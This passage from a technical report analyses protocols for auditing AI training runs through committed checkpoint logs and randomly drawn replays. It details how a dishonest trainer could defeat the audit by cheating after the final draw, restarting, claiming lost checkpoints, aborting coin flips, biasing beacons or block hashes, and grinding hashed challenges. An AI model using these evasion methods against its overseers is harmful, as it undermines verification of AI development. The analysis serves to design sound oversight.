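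Nguyen and colleagues have not built the ledger. They calculated the storage figures from the size of one real checkpoint and the number of checkpoints each method would keep. Their measured pass rates come from draws made at the start of each run, against a forger who ignored the draws. They consider this equivalent for the attacks they tested, but not for a scientist who watches the draws appear.

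### When the draws run out

Nguyen and colleagues describe a flaw in their own protocol. The verifier checks a fixed total of ten segments, and the scientist learns which ones epoch by epoch. After the tenth draw, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it.

All ten draws fall in the first 80% of the run with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, which leaves the scientist free to cheat in the last fifth because none of it will be replayed. Shorter unchecked stretches are more common. In a run of 25 epochs, all ten draws appear before the last epoch begins about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). On average, the last 1.8 epochs, or 7% of the training, go unchecked. More draws reduce the problem, but even with 29, the last epoch goes unchecked about 31% of the time.

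A Trainer who trains honestly until the tenth draw appears and cheats only afterward never risks exposure, so no fine can deter this strategy. If the tenth draw comes in the last epoch, the Trainer completes an honest run. The end of a run may also be the most useful part to control. Because a model's memory of its training examples fades, banned data would probably leave the strongest trace in the delivered model if the Trainer used them last.

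The draws that have already appeared can help a scientist cheat even before the tenth. If eight appear by the halfway point, only two are left for the second half. A scientist who then fabricates 60% of that half, which is 30% of the whole run, passes with probability 0.4², or 16%. If all ten draws were hidden, fabricating 30% of the run would pass 2.8% of the time. Eight or more draws appear by halfway in only about 5% of runs, but the scientist can wait to see whether that happens before deciding to fabricate.

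The flaw comes from revealing the draws during the run, not from committing during it. A Trainer with enough disk space can publish a root per epoch, keep all the checkpoints, and let the Inspector draw all the segments after the last root. The roots still prevent the Trainer from rewriting the early epochs, but the Trainer no longer saves storage.

### Two ways to keep drawing

Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that nobody can use the draws in one epoch to predict later ones. To replay an average of ten segments from a log of 1,000, that probability would be 1%. After each root appears, the Inspector could hash the new public random value together with each segment's number and replay the segments whose hashes fall in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Liu and Sharma already select steps this way, also at 1%.

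The number of replays now varies. If the Trainer has fabricated *a* segments, the chance that the Inspector misses all of them is 0.99ᵃ. With 300 fabricated segments this is 4.9%, compared with 2.8% for ten hidden draws. The chance is higher because the Inspector replays five segments or fewer in about 7% of runs. Raising the probability to 1.2% lowers the pass rate to 2.7% and adds two replays on average. The Inspector also has to be prepared for 16 or more replays, which about one in twenty runs requires.

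The other fix is a quota. The Trainer commits after every 100 segments, and the Inspector draws exactly one from each hundred. Whatever has happened so far, the Trainer knows the next hundred will get one draw. Its best plan is to spread the fabricated segments evenly. If it puts 30 in each hundred, it passes with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. If it instead fabricates three whole hundreds and trains the rest honestly, it is certain to fail.

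| Fabricated segments out of 1,000 | Ten hidden draws after the run | Independent 1% checks | One draw per hundred, fabrication spread evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 34.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |
| 300 | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The quota has a fixed workload and matches the hidden draws almost exactly, so it seems better when the pieces are large. It works badly with small pieces, while independent checks work with pieces of any size. Nguyen and colleagues' image classifier has only three or four segments per epoch, so one draw per epoch would mean replaying about 30% of the run. Committing every five epochs and drawing two segments each time would keep the total at ten replays, but would raise peak storage from 60 to about 107 megabytes.

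### Two logs, or none

So far we have assumed that the Inspector knows which log to draw from. But a Trainer could equivocate by signing one log for a regulator and another for a customer, and showing each only its own. If the Trainer can also decide after a draw which log is official, each additional log gives it another chance at a favorable draw, and the bound T·p applies.

To guard against this, a root counts only if the Trainer has entered it in one agreed public register. Websites already have a similar system. Certification authorities issue certificates that vouch for a site's identity, and a wrongly issued one can help an impostor. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs of these certificates that anyone can audit. They intend browsers and other clients to eventually refuse certificates that do not appear in a log,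 which would force the authorities to log every certificate.

A register of training runs must also be append-only, so that the Trainer can add to its log but never change or remove what is there. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a late draft of the same specification from the internet standards body IETF, uses Merkle trees to prove that each version of a log contains every earlier one. The eight-leaf tree from the start shows how this consistency proof works. Suppose the log had six pieces on Tuesday and eight on Wednesday. Tuesday's root is the hash of h0123 and h45. Wednesday's root is the hash of h0123 and h4567, where h4567 is the hash of h45 and h67. The Trainer hands over h0123, h45 and h67. The Inspector combines the first two to get Tuesday's root, then all three to get Wednesday's. If the Trainer had altered one of the first six pieces between the two days, it would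 need a hash collision to make both roots match. For a log of 1,000 pieces, the proof has at most eleven hashes.

Consistency proofs do not help if two Inspectors see different logs and never talk to each other, because each log can be consistent with its own past. An earlier draft by Laurie explains that people can efficiently detect a log that does this by comparing tree roots and consistency proofs. The same check applies to whoever runs the register. Inspectors therefore need to exchange the latest root regularly, and rival states would probably each want to keep a full copy of the register.

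Posting roots during the run adds very little data, but honest Trainers might not want them to be public. The roots hide the weights, but competitors can tell from the posting dates when a run began, how quickly it progressed and when it stopped. A Trainer could hide some of this by posting a root every day, whether or not it had trained anything.

A register also shows nothing about a run that the Trainer never enters. As with certificates, the remedy has to come from the customers, publishers or regulators who receive the model, who can refuse one that has no registered log. This works only for a model that the Trainer wants others to accept. To find a model that the Trainer keeps for its own use, an Inspector needs evidence from outside the log, such as chip accounting.

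Registering every small experiment would be a burden, and neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Liu and Sharma ask for it. Nguyen and colleagues let scientists explore freely off the ledger and register only the candidates they want verified, posting the full plan for each before its training starts. They say that their system does not check how the scientist arrived at the plan. Liu and Sharma's leaderboard can list unverified runs next to verified ones, so readers can decide how much the difference matters. In an agreement between states, registering only runs above a size threshold would reduce paperwork, but the parties would have to watch for large runs disguised as several small ones.

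### Restarts and abandoned branches

Long training runs crash, and engineers restart them from an earlier checkpoint. They may also go back deliberately, for example after discovering that a faulty chip has corrupted the weights. If the Trainer returns from segment 620 to checkpoint 580, the log has two versions of segments 581 to 620, the first of which is an abandoned branch.

A dishonest Trainer can use restarts to escape draws that land on fabricated segments. Under the quota of one draw per hundred segments, a Trainer that fabricates 30 in each hundred fails each draw with probability 0.3. If the Inspector lets it blame a bad disk once per hundred, go back and commit to a new version, it faces a new draw and gets past each hundred with probability 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Its chance of passing all ten hundreds rises from 2.8% to 39%.

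Liu and Sharma rule this out by allowing only one attempt per nonce. They add that a cheating trainer would need about 100 full attempts on average, because their system checks 1% of the steps. That figure holds only if about 460 steps are invalid, which gives each run a 1% chance of passing. With 100 invalid steps, a run passes 37% of the time, and the trainer would need fewer than three attempts on average. The trainer could also abandon an attempt as soon as a check hit an invalid step, long before the run finished, so the protection comes from the limit on attempts.

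A limit of one attempt is reasonable for a leaderboard, but if the same limit applied to a three-month run on thousands of chips, a power cut could make an honest developer lose its certificate. Liu and Sharma's website can save its verification state if the trainer disconnects, which should cover short interruptions.

A less strict rule lets the Trainer go back to an earlier checkpoint but keeps every branch in the log and open to sampling. When the Trainer goes back, it adds a record naming the checkpoint it is resuming from, and the new segments follow the abandoned ones. The register is append-only, so the Trainer cannot delete anything from it. The Inspector draws from all the segments, including abandoned ones, and the Trainer must still answer any draw it received before going back, so it cannot avoid a draw by restarting.

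Keeping the branches also prevents the Trainer from using restarts to explain missing chip time. Otherwise it could train an undeclared model for a week and blame the lost week on a crash. The Inspector can replay an abandoned segment to confirm that the chips did the work. However, a crash in the middle of a segment leaves no final checkpoint to commit to, so nobody can check the work done in that segment. Twenty crashes in a run of 1,000 segments could leave up to 20 segments, or 2% of the run, uncheckable. Shorter segments would reduce this amount but need more storage.

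Honest Trainers have to store the abandoned checkpoints until the draw, and the Inspector has to replay some segments that contributed nothing to the final model. Hardware faults are harder to deal with, since a segment corrupted by a memory error fails an exact replay. The Inspector can excuse such a segment if the Trainer reported the fault and abandoned the branch before the draw. A dishonest Trainer gains little from this, because it has to train the segment again anyway. A fault reported after the draw should count as a failure, because otherwise any Trainer caught cheating could blame its hardware.

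### Checkpoints that the trainer has lost

Suppose the Inspector draws segment 412 and the Trainer replies that the disk is unreadable. If the Inspector always accepts this excuse, the Trainer can claim to have lost every fabricated segment that is drawn and is certain to pass. Accepting the excuse even once makes a large difference. If a tenth of the log is fabricated and the Inspector draws 29 segments, the Trainer passes 4.7% of the time when no lost segments are forgiven and 20% of the time when one is. An Inspector who forgives one lost segment would need 46 draws to bring that chance back below 5%.

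The safest rule is to count a failure to open a segment as a failed replay. Su and colleagues require the provider to keep its evidence available or risk losing its deposit. Similarly, the IETF draft treats a certificate log's failure to prove that it included a promised certificate as evidence that the log is operating incorrectly. The draft also lets clients continue while they wait for the proof, because networks are sometimes slow. A Trainer could also get a few days to produce a segment, as long as the commitment already fixes what it has to produce.

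A strict rule punishes honest Trainers whose disks really do fail. Suppose each stored checkpoint has a 0.1% chance of being unreadable. Opening both ends of 29 segments takes up to 58 checkpoints, and the chance that at least one is missing is 5.6%. Su and colleagues' conditions for a working deposit show how much this matters. In their model, honesty pays better than cheating if

(d − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − d)V

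Here d is the chance that the audit catches cheating, η the chance that it wrongly fails an honest provider, R the fee and L the deposit. C and C′ are the costs of honest and dishonest training, and V is what the provider gains if the cheating succeeds.

Suppose the fee R is 120, honest training costs 100, cheating saves 10 and a hidden backdoor is worth 10,000. With 29 draws and a tenth of the log fabricated, the probability of detection d is 0.953. Su and colleagues assume that the wrongful failure rate η is 0.5%, so R + L must exceed 506, which requires a deposit L of about 386. An honest provider then loses an average of 2.5 to wrongful failures, out of a profit of 20. If unreadable disks raise η to 6.1%, R + L must exceed 538 and the average loss rises to 33. That is more than the honest provider's profit, so it should turn the job down.

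Keeping a second copy of each checkpoint on a separate disk solves most of this. If the disks fail independently, both copies of a checkpoint are unreadable one time in a million, and the chance of missing any of the 58 checkpoints falls to about 0.006%. For the 8-billion-weight model, a second copy of the log takes another 96 terabytes if the trainer commits to a single root at the end of the run, but only about 2 terabytes if it commits to a root every 20 segments and hands over the drawn segments immediately.

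## Who should draw the segments, and with what randomness?

Once the Trainer's root is in the register, someone has to pick the segments to replay in a way that the Trainer can neither predict nor influence. The Trainer also needs protection from the Inspector, which sees two checkpoints and the data used between them for each drawn segment. An Inspector that can influence the draw can read whichever parts of the log interest it most. Outsiders who rely on the result, such as a customer or a third state, may also want to check later that the Inspector replayed the segments that were drawn.

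Bonneau's 2025 talk to cryptographers, *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, sets a similar standard for any public source of randomness: attackers should be unable to predict, manipulate or block it. With fair draws, the log of 1,000 segments with a tenth fabricated has a 4.7% chance of escaping detection after 29 draws, and any bias in the attacker's favor would raise that chance.

### The Inspector's own coins

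The Inspector can wait for the root, then take random bytes from its own computer and turn them into a list of 29 segments. The Trainer could foresee the list only by bribing the Inspector's staff or breaking into its computer. Nobody else takes part, so no outside service can fail at the wrong moment. This is enough for an Inspector who worries only about being cheated.

The Trainer, however, sees only a list of segment numbers. Suppose it wants to keep secret a method used in ten of its 1,000 segments. A fair draw of 29 segments includes at least one of the ten 26% of the time, so the Trainer has little ground for complaint when the Inspector asks for one. Four such hits in four inspections would be suspicious, because fair draws produce them only 0.4% of the time, but by then the Inspector has seen four of the secret segments. Su and colleagues say that their protocol gives opened data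 no privacy, so an Inspector who picked segments deliberately would learn what was in them.

An Inspector could also rig the draw in the Trainer's favour, by listing 29 segments that both know were trained honestly and calling the list random. A customer reading the certificate could not tell. Su and colleagues assume an honest majority on their audit committee. That assumption can be slightly weaker if outsiders can check the draw, because the Inspector can then still lie about what a replay showed, but not about which segments it had to replay.

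As a partial remedy, the Inspector can choose a secret seed before the root arrives, send the Trainer its hash, and reveal the seed afterwards. The seed determines the segments, so the Inspector cannot react to anything it learns after sending the hash. But it could have tried seeds in advance until it found one that selects the segments it wants. About one seed in 45,000 produces a list that includes three particular segments, and a laptop can find such a seed in seconds. The Trainer is safe only if it adds some randomness of its own.

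Inspectors sometimes have good reasons to choose a particular segment, for example when one of its steps has an unusually large update. An agreement might let them do this openly by allowing 29 random draws and three chosen ones, which the Inspector has to label as chosen. The formula applies to the 29, and the Trainer knows how much of its log the Inspector can choose.

### A coin flip between the two sides

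If both sides contribute to the seed, neither has to trust the other's coins. After the Trainer has published its root:

1. The Inspector picks a random 32-byte string a, and the Trainer picks a random 32-byte string b.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its string.
3. When both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its string, and the other side hashes it to check that it matches.
4. Both compute the seed as H(a ‖ b).

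The hash hides each string until the reveal and stops its owner from changing it, so the seed is unpredictable as long as one of the two strings was random, even if the other side chose its string carefully.

If the two sides combined their strings with XOR (adding them bit by bit) instead of hashing them together, the Trainer could know the seed before it trained anything. It could send back the Inspector's hash as its own, wait for the Inspector to reveal a, and then reveal a as well. Any string XORed with itself gives all zeros, so the seed would be all zeros. Hashing the strings together prevents this, and so does putting each party's name inside its hash.

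The main weakness is in step 3, where whoever reveals last learns the seed before the other party does. If the Trainer goes last, it can work out the 29 segments while b is still secret, see that one of them is fabricated, and report a broken connection. Starting again gives the Trainer a second draw, which roughly doubles its chance of passing by the bound T·p (the exact figure is 9.2%). After five attempts the chance is 21%. If the Inspector goes last, it can break off whenever the draw misses all ten of the Trainer's secret segments, and one extra attempt raises its chance of drawing at least one from 26% to 45%.

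Bonneau describes practically every multi-party beacon as a patch for this attack. One patch is to punish whoever fails to reveal. A Trainer that doesn't reveal fails the inspection, just as it does when it cannot open a segment, and an Inspector that doesn't reveal gets no segments until the next scheduled inspection. This works if both sides accept that a power cut has the same consequences as cheating. Bonneau also points out that a deposit is hard to size when nobody knows how much the attacker stands to gain.

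With more participants, each can split its string into shares and give them to the others, who can rebuild the string if it goes missing. This requires an honest majority, which two parties lack if either cheats. Richard Cleve showed in 1986 that no ordinary protocol can guarantee a fair coin when half of the participants may be dishonest. Bonneau and three co-authors proved in 2025 that a fair coin without an honest majority requires a function that takes a minimum time to compute, which is the idea behind the delay functions discussed below.

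Anyone who has the hashes and the strings can recompute the seed, but they cannot tell whether a broken connection was an accident or whether the Trainer and the Inspector colluded. The coin flip protects the two sides from each other, but it does not protect the public if they collude, because they can choose a and b together and leave a record that looks flawless.

### Public beacons

A randomness beacon publishes values that neither side produces. Bonneau traces the idea to Michael Rabin in 1983 and lists lotteries and election audits among its uses. An election audit closely resembles a training inspection, because the losing side has to accept that nobody chose which ballots were recounted.

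NIST runs its randomness beacon alone. Cloudflare's documentation, in a passage about the years before other beacons existed, describes it as centralised and only a prototype. Even if a beacon is technically mature, a single operator can see a value before publishing it, pass it to a friend, or discard it and publish another. A signature proves who published the value but not how they picked it. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* points out that an attacker needs to control only one party to tamper with such a beacon.

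drand spreads the work over many operators, who call themselves the League of Entropy. The founding members were Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, Kudelski Security, Protocol Labs and the University of Chile. They hold one signing key in shares, so that a set number of them can sign together but no smaller group can. A line on a graph shows how this is possible. Take the line y = 5 + 3x and let the secret be its height at zero, which is 5. Give three operators one point each: (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two points determine the line and hence the secret, while a single point fits a line through any height at zero. In drand the operators never reconstruct the key. They combine partial signatures in the same way as the points, and the setup creates the shares without anyone ever holding the whole key.

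In each round, every operator signs the round number with its share and sends the partial signature to the others. (The older of drand's two main networks also includes the previous round's signature.) Anyone with enough partial signatures can combine them into the full signature, whose hash is the round's random value. drand uses the BLS scheme, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, which allows only one valid signature for a given key and message, whichever operators contribute to it, so the operators can't choose between several valid signatures. Many other schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, which would let a signer make several valid signatures and publish the most convenient.

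Anyone can check the signature against the network's public key, so it is safe to get the value from an untrusted source (McClurg 2023, *A guide on how to use drand properly*). An outsider reviewing an inspection years later needs only the public key, the round number and the signature to check the value.

The older network publishes a value every 30 seconds. A newer one, quicknet, has done so every 3 seconds since August 2023. Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, gives the threshold as 12 of 22 nodes. In a March 2025 talk, Bonneau gave it as 11 of 20. The threshold must always exceed half of the nodes, but the membership changes, so an agreement should say who must be running the beacon for its values to count.

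Eleven colluding operators could compute every future value. They could not change any of them, because each value follows from the key and the round number, but foreseeing the draw is enough to undermine an inspection. Nobody would notice, because the values would still pass every check. drand's *Security Model* recommends that the operators replace their shares often, so that a thief who has collected six has to start again. Replacing shares does not help once a thief has eleven valid ones, because the public key and the values that follow from it stay the same. Bonneau therefore advises changing the key itself from time to time.

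Blocking new values is easier than predicting them. If ten of the 20 operators go offline or refuse to sign, no new values appear until one of them resumes signing.

### Naming the round

Quicknet produces a value every 3 seconds, or 1,200 an hour. If an agreement says only that the draw will use "a drand value from that afternoon", the person who picks the value has thousands of draws to choose from. With 1,200 draws, a Trainer almost certainly passes, and an Inspector can almost certainly find a draw that includes any particular segment.

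The two sides therefore have to agree on the round in advance, through a rule that leaves no choice to anyone: the draw uses the first round that begins after the root's timestamp plus a fixed margin. drand's *Concepts* gives the formula for the round that is current at any past or future time:

round = ⌊(time − start) / period⌋ + 1

In this formula, start is the time of round 1, period is the number of seconds between rounds, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Quicknet's start is 1,692,803,367 seconds after the beginning of 1970. Suppose the register stamps a root at 12:00:01 UTC on 1 October 2026 and the margin is one hour. At 13:00:01 the current round is 32,685,412, which began a second earlier. The draw uses the next round, 32,685,413, which begins at 13:00:03.

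The Trainer must not supply the timestamp, or it could backdate its root by more than the margin and build a log to suit the beacon value.

The margin covers clock errors, the time the root needs to reach everyone, and people who see a value slightly early. According to drand, an eavesdropper on the operators' traffic could see a value a fraction of a second before they do. Someone who controls one operator and takes nearly half of the others offline could hold the last missing partial signature, finish the value alone and keep it secret for a while. But the honest operators sign only when a round is due, so neither attacker learns anything about the value before the scheduled time, when the root has already been in the register for an hour. Algorand's *Usage and Best Practices for Randomness Beacon*, advice for programs on the Algorand blockchain, also recommends committing to a round several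 rounds ahead and says that more is better.

The same advice covers beacons that skip rounds or close down, which is a real possibility over the life of a treaty. drand's fastnet network started in March 2023, and by that October the League expected to switch it off in early 2024. During a short outage the Inspector can wait, because the value of a quicknet round does not depend on when the operators sign it. If the network closes for good, the two sides need a second source that they named beforehand, and they should switch to it only after a long outage. Otherwise a Trainer that had obtained the value early could knock drand offline whenever it disliked the draw and get a second draw from the fallback.

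### Block hashes and RANDAO

The draw can use the hash of a later blockchain block instead of a beacon value, as Nguyen and colleagues propose and Su and colleagues allow. Anyone can look up the hash afterwards, but whoever makes the block has some influence over it. DIA, a company that supplies data to blockchain programs, advises against using the latest block hash because miners can manipulate it.

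How much influence depends on the type of chain. On Bitcoin, miners have to do a great deal of computation to find a valid block. A miner who is in league with the Trainer can throw away a valid block whose hash leads to a bad draw, and somebody else may then find the next one. If the miner has a share α of the computing power, the Trainer's chance of passing becomes

p / (1 − α(1 − p))

A miner with 10% of the mining power can raise a 4.7% chance to 5.2%, and one with 30% can raise it to 6.6%. The miner also loses the reward for each block it discards.

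On a chain where making a block takes almost no computation, a block hash is about the worst source of randomness available. The block's maker can reorder the entries or change a spare byte, look at the new hash and try again. A million attempts are easy, and with 29 draws they make it practically certain that one will pass. This could affect a research ledger run by a few universities, because the scientist's own department might make the next block.

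Ethereum has had a dedicated source of randomness, called RANDAO, since 2020. Every 12 seconds, the network chooses one participant, the proposer, to add a block. The block includes a value derived from the proposer's secret key, and the network mixes this value into a running total. The proposer cannot pick a different value, but it can skip its turn, which leaves the total unchanged. If the Trainer or its allies hold the last j turns before the draw, they can choose among 2ʲ totals by publishing or skipping each block.

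| Last turns held | Totals to choose from | Chance that the log passes 29 draws | Draws needed to keep T·p below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4.7% | 29 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.2% | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 18% | 42 |
| 3 | 8 | 32% | 49 |
| 5 | 32 | 79% | 62 |

Ethereum assigns turns in proportion to the money each participant has locked up as a deposit. Someone with a tenth of the total holds the last turn before a random moment 10% of the time, the last two 1% of the time, and so on. Averaged over all these cases, the false log passes 5.3% of the time, which is too rare to justify much effort. But Ethereum announces its proposers several minutes ahead, and the same participant gets three turns in a row about seven times a day. A Trainer that could time its root so that the draw came just after those turns would pass 32% of the time. A one-hour margin between the root and the draw prevents this,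 because the Trainer has to post its root before it can know who will hold those turns.

A proposer who skips a turn loses the reward for that block. Bonneau reports that withholding is still profitable, citing a 2024 analysis by Kaya Alpturer and Matthew Weinberg in which proposers withhold to gain influence over Ethereum. A Trainer with a false log to protect would have a much stronger motive, and the lost reward would be small compared with the cost of a large training run. RANDAO therefore seems acceptable with a long margin and perhaps 20 extra draws to cover someone who holds three turns, but it has no advantage over drand for an Inspector who can use either.

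### Making the last contribution useless

Skipping a turn or breaking off a coin flip benefits the last party because it can see the result before acting. A delay function removes that advantage by making the result slow to compute. It runs a fixed number of steps, each needing the previous step's output, so adding machines doesn't speed it up. A *verifiable* delay function also produces a short proof of the result that anyone can check quickly.

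The usual example of a delay function is repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number each time. With a starting value of 3 and a divisor of 77, the sequence is 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. Real versions use numbers with hundreds of digits and billions of steps. Anyone who knows the factors of the divisor (here 7 and 11) can take a shortcut, so two rivals would both have to be sure that nobody knew them. The Chia blockchain, which has used a delay function since 2021, squares in a class group, a mathematical structure that needs no secret factors.

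With such a function, the two sides no longer need to post hashes of their random strings before the coin flip. Each side posts its string openly within, say, one minute. The program hashes the strings together and runs the result through the function, which takes an hour on the reference machine. The last side to post has at most a minute to choose its string, and it would need hardware 60 times faster than the reference machine to learn the outcome in time. Going silent afterwards doesn't help, because the other side can finish the computation alone.

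The protection disappears abruptly if someone does have hardware that fast. They could test as many strings as they have machines, so a thousand machines would mean T = 1,000. Bonneau lists other drawbacks: someone has to do the slow computation, the security assumptions are fairly new, and a party with faster hardware may learn the result early. Learning it early does no harm here because the log is already fixed. An hour's delay also doesn't matter for a run that took 90 days.

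However, the draw needs both strings. If the Inspector's is missing, the Trainer's string is the only input, and the Trainer may have tested thousands of candidates in advance to find one that gives a favorable draw. If the Inspector fails to post, the protocol should open a new window rather than draw from the Trainer's string alone.

### From seed to segments

Whatever the source, both sides end up with a seed, usually 32 bytes, and have to turn it into 29 different segment numbers. Careless arithmetic can bias the draw even when the seed is good. McClurg describes the common mistake of dividing the random number by the number of options and keeping the remainder. If one random byte picks the winner among seven lottery players, its 256 possible values can't be split evenly, so four players win on 37 values each and three on only 36.

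The same mistake can be far worse for a training log. One byte can never select a segment above number 255, so a Trainer that noticed this could fabricate the other 744 segments of a 1,000-segment log without risk. Two bytes could select any segment, but each of the first 536 would be about 1.5% more likely to be chosen than each of the rest.

The usual solution, rejection sampling, throws away the values that cause the imbalance. For a log of m segments:

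1. Hash the seed together with a counter that starts at 0, and read the first eight bytes of the result as a whole number x.
2. If x is at or above the largest multiple of m that does not exceed 2⁶⁴, discard it, add one to the counter and go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise take the remainder of x divided by m as a segment number.
4. If that segment is already on the list, ignore it. Add one to the counter and repeat until the list has 29 segments.

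With eight bytes and a thousand segments, step 2 almost never discards anything, and McClurg calls the bias from skipping it negligible. Keeping the step is easy and avoids an argument about the bias. The two sides should write these steps into their agreement instead of relying on a programming language's built-in random generator, since a different version of the software might produce a different list from the same seed. They also have to settle m before the draw. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and get the same 29 numbers.

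If the seed also includes the Trainer's roots, as Su and colleagues' does, two Trainers who commit at the same moment get different draws.

### What two rival states could accept

Neither state would accept random numbers the other generated in private, and a state that distrusts Washington is unlikely to accept NIST's beacon. drand is more plausible. League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* lists members in the United States, Chile, Switzerland and France, among others. But the operators are companies and universities, which governments can pressure. If one state and its allies could pressure eleven of them, the other state would have reason to fear that its rival could learn the draws in advance.

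The states could ask drand and each other for randomness at the same time:

1. The Trainer's state registers the root.
2. Within 20 minutes, each state registers the hash of a random string.
3. Within the next 20 minutes, each state reveals its string.
4. An hour after the root, drand publishes the named round, and the seed is the hash of both strings and the drand value.

A cheating state that doesn't control the beacon gains nothing by breaking off in step 3, because the drand value is still unknown. A state that secretly controls eleven operators knows the value, but it had to register the hash of its own string before it saw the other side's, so it cannot choose its string to suit the draw. It can only refuse to reveal its string, which everyone sees and which counts as a failed inspection. To bias the draw, a state would have to corrupt the beacon and also get away with breaking off.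 If the states posted their strings without registering hashes first, a state that controlled the beacon could post last, after testing millions of strings against the drand value to find one that gave a favorable draw.

Two states could also run their own version of drand with two operators, both of whom must sign, so that neither could predict a value alone. The last to sign would still see the result first, but refusing to sign would not produce a new draw, because the same message always has the same signature. The other side could keep asking for that signature. However, either state could block the system completely. drand's setup procedure also assumes that fewer than half of the operators are malicious, so two rivals would need another way to create the key.

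All this is excessive for a company that pays a cloud provider. The provider is unlikely to control eleven drand operators, and a single named round gives both sides a draw that anyone can check. They exchange no messages, and neither can quit partway. Between states, not having to trust the operators is worth the extra 40 minutes and two short strings.

| Source | Who could foresee the draw | Who could bias it | Can a third party check it? |
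| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector's own coins, after the root | Only the Inspector, unless someone breaks into its computer | The Inspector, without limit | No |
| Joint coin flip | The last side to reveal, just before the other | The last side to reveal, by breaking off: 4.7% becomes 9.2% after one retry | Yes, unless the two sides collude |
| Public beacon | NIST: its operator. drand: 11 of 20 operators together | NIST: its operator. drand: nobody | NIST: only who published the value. drand: yes |
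| Block hash or RANDAO | The makers of the last blocks | Block hash: its maker, almost without limit on some chains. RANDAO: whoever holds the last turns, 9.2% with one and 32% with three | Yes, but not whether someone skipped a turn on purpose |
| Delay function on both sides' strings | Someone with faster hardware, after both strings are in | Nobody, unless their hardware can finish before the deadline for posting | Yes, from the strings and the proof |

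## Can the challenge be computed from the commitment itself?

The draws described so far all require, at the right moment, an Inspector to pick a seed, a rival to answer messages, or a beacon that is still running. The Trainer can do without them by hashing its own root and converting the result into segment numbers. The output looks random, and the Trainer cannot compute it until its log is finished.

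1. The Trainer builds the Merkle tree over its log and gets the root.
2. It joins the root to the public facts about the run and hashes everything together:

   seed = H(label ‖ run identifier ‖ dataset root ‖ hash of code and settings ‖ hash of final model ‖ m ‖ k ‖ root)

The label names the protocol and its version, m is the number of segments, and k is the number of draws.
3. It expands the seed into k different segment numbers, using the same counter and rejection rule that turns a beacon value into a list.
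4. It opens those segments and packages the checkpoints, batch lists and Merkle paths together.
5. Anyone who receives the package repeats steps 2 and 3, checks that the Trainer opened the right segments, verifies the paths and replays the segments.

Computing the challenge from the commitment is called the Fiat-Shamir derivation. It is appealing because the Trainer does everything alone and the package is equally convincing to every later reader. A reviewer, a customer and a court could each check the draw in a different year without trusting the others. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) make the same point about cryptographic proofs in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, where they say that a proof needing no input from the verifier is useful when there may be many verifiers.

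### Where the idea comes from

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published this technique in 1986. They started with a protocol in which a person proves their identity by sending a commitment, receiving a random challenge and answering it. They replaced the random challenge with a hash of the commitment and a message, so no other party had to send a challenge, and the protocol became a digital signature scheme.

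Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol looks much more like a training inspection. The prover writes out a very long proof in a special format, which lets a verifier detect a false proof by reading a few random places. The prover hashes the proof into a Merkle tree, sends the root, and opens the places the verifier picks. In 1994 Silvio Micali applied the Fiat-Shamir trick to this protocol, so that a hash of the root determines the places.

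Sampled replay has the same outline but lacks the special format that spreads any error over a large part of the proof. If a Trainer fabricates one segment in 1,000, the other 999 still replay correctly.

Du, Jia and colleagues (2004) brought the approach to outsourced computing in *Uncheatable grid computing*. They ask how a supervisor can tell whether a remote participant has computed a function for every input it received or only for some. The participant commits to all its results with a Merkle tree, and the supervisor recomputes a random few. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) contrasts this with its own method, which gives the same task to several workers.

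Murugesan and Du's *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery* describes a search for drug molecules with 10 billion results, of which the supervisor rechecks 1,000. Sending all the results would take 20 gigabytes, while the commitment and its openings take 0.53 megabytes. A participant who skipped 1% of the work would pass all 1,000 checks about 0.004% of the time. The paper lists a non-interactive version, which needs no message from the supervisor, among the improvements to the scheme.

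### Grinding

The hashed challenge is weak because the Trainer sees the draw before anyone else has seen the root. If the draw hits a fabricated segment, the Trainer can throw the root away, change something trivial and hash again without anyone learning about the discarded attempts.

Each attempt takes little compute. The Trainer chooses the salt in every leaf, so it can get a new seed by changing one. In a log of 1,000 segments, that means rehashing the leaf and the ten nodes above it, then computing the seed. The Trainer reads the new list only until it reaches a fabricated segment, so an attempt takes about 22 hashes. With a tenth of the log fabricated and 29 draws, an attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time, and the Trainer needs 21 attempts on average. A laptop does this in less than a thousandth of a second.

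A Trainer willing to spend a little longer can fabricate most of the run. If 60% of the segments are fabricated, the chance that 29 draws miss all of them is about 1.5 in a trillion. But a graphics chip computes something like ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so one chip would need only about a quarter of an hour to find a root whose draws miss them all.

Grinding also lets an honest Trainer decide what outsiders see. If ten segments use a secret method, a 29-segment draw misses all of them 74% of the time, so one or two attempts are usually enough to keep them hidden. A Trainer could avoid an unreadable checkpoint in the same way.

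Hashing several parties' roots together doesn't solve the problem. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking AI answers computed by a network of machines, every machine posts a Merkle root, and a hash of all the roots is the seed that determines which positions to check. The last machine to post can try different roots of its own and post the one that gives the positions it likes best. *VeriLLM* argues that nobody can predict the positions when committing, because the seed does not exist until all the roots are public, but the last machine can compute the seed for each candidate root before posting. To prevent this, the machines would have to hide their roots until everyone had committed.

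Blockchains that draw randomness from their own blocks have the same problem. Cardano's *cps-0021*, which describes how participants could manipulate that blockchain's randomness, estimates that grinding to a depth of 20 blocks costs about $56 and to a depth of 50 about $3.1 billion. Each additional block multiplies the cost by about 1.8, so searching a longer chain of choices soon becomes too expensive.

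### How many draws make grinding hopeless?

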